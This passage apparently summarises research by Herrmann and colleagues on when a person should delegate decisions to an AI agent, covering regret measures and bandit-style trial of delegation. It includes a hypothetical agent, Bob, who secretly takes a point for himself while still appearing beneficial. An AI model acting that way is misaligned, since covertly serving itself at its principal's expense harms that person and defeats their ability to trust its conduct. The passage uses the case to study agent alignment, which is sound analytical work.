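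Low or negative regret against having no agent is poor evidence of alignment. If Bob took his point in secret, Alice's regret for using him would be −0.23, even though an honest agent with the same opportunities would have earned her one point more. The comparison also depends on which decisions she hands over, so an agent worth using for one kind of task may be a bad choice for another. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently rich range of possible decisions, Alice should be willing to let an agent make all of them only if she would agree with its preferences once she learned its beliefs and values.

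If the same kind of decision recurs, Alice can treat it as a bandit problem with two options, deciding herself or delegating. In preliminary simulations, a standard bandit algorithm approached the better choice. Herrmann and colleagues point out that such trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, so for the riskiest decisions Alice has to judge the agent's values and abilities in advance.
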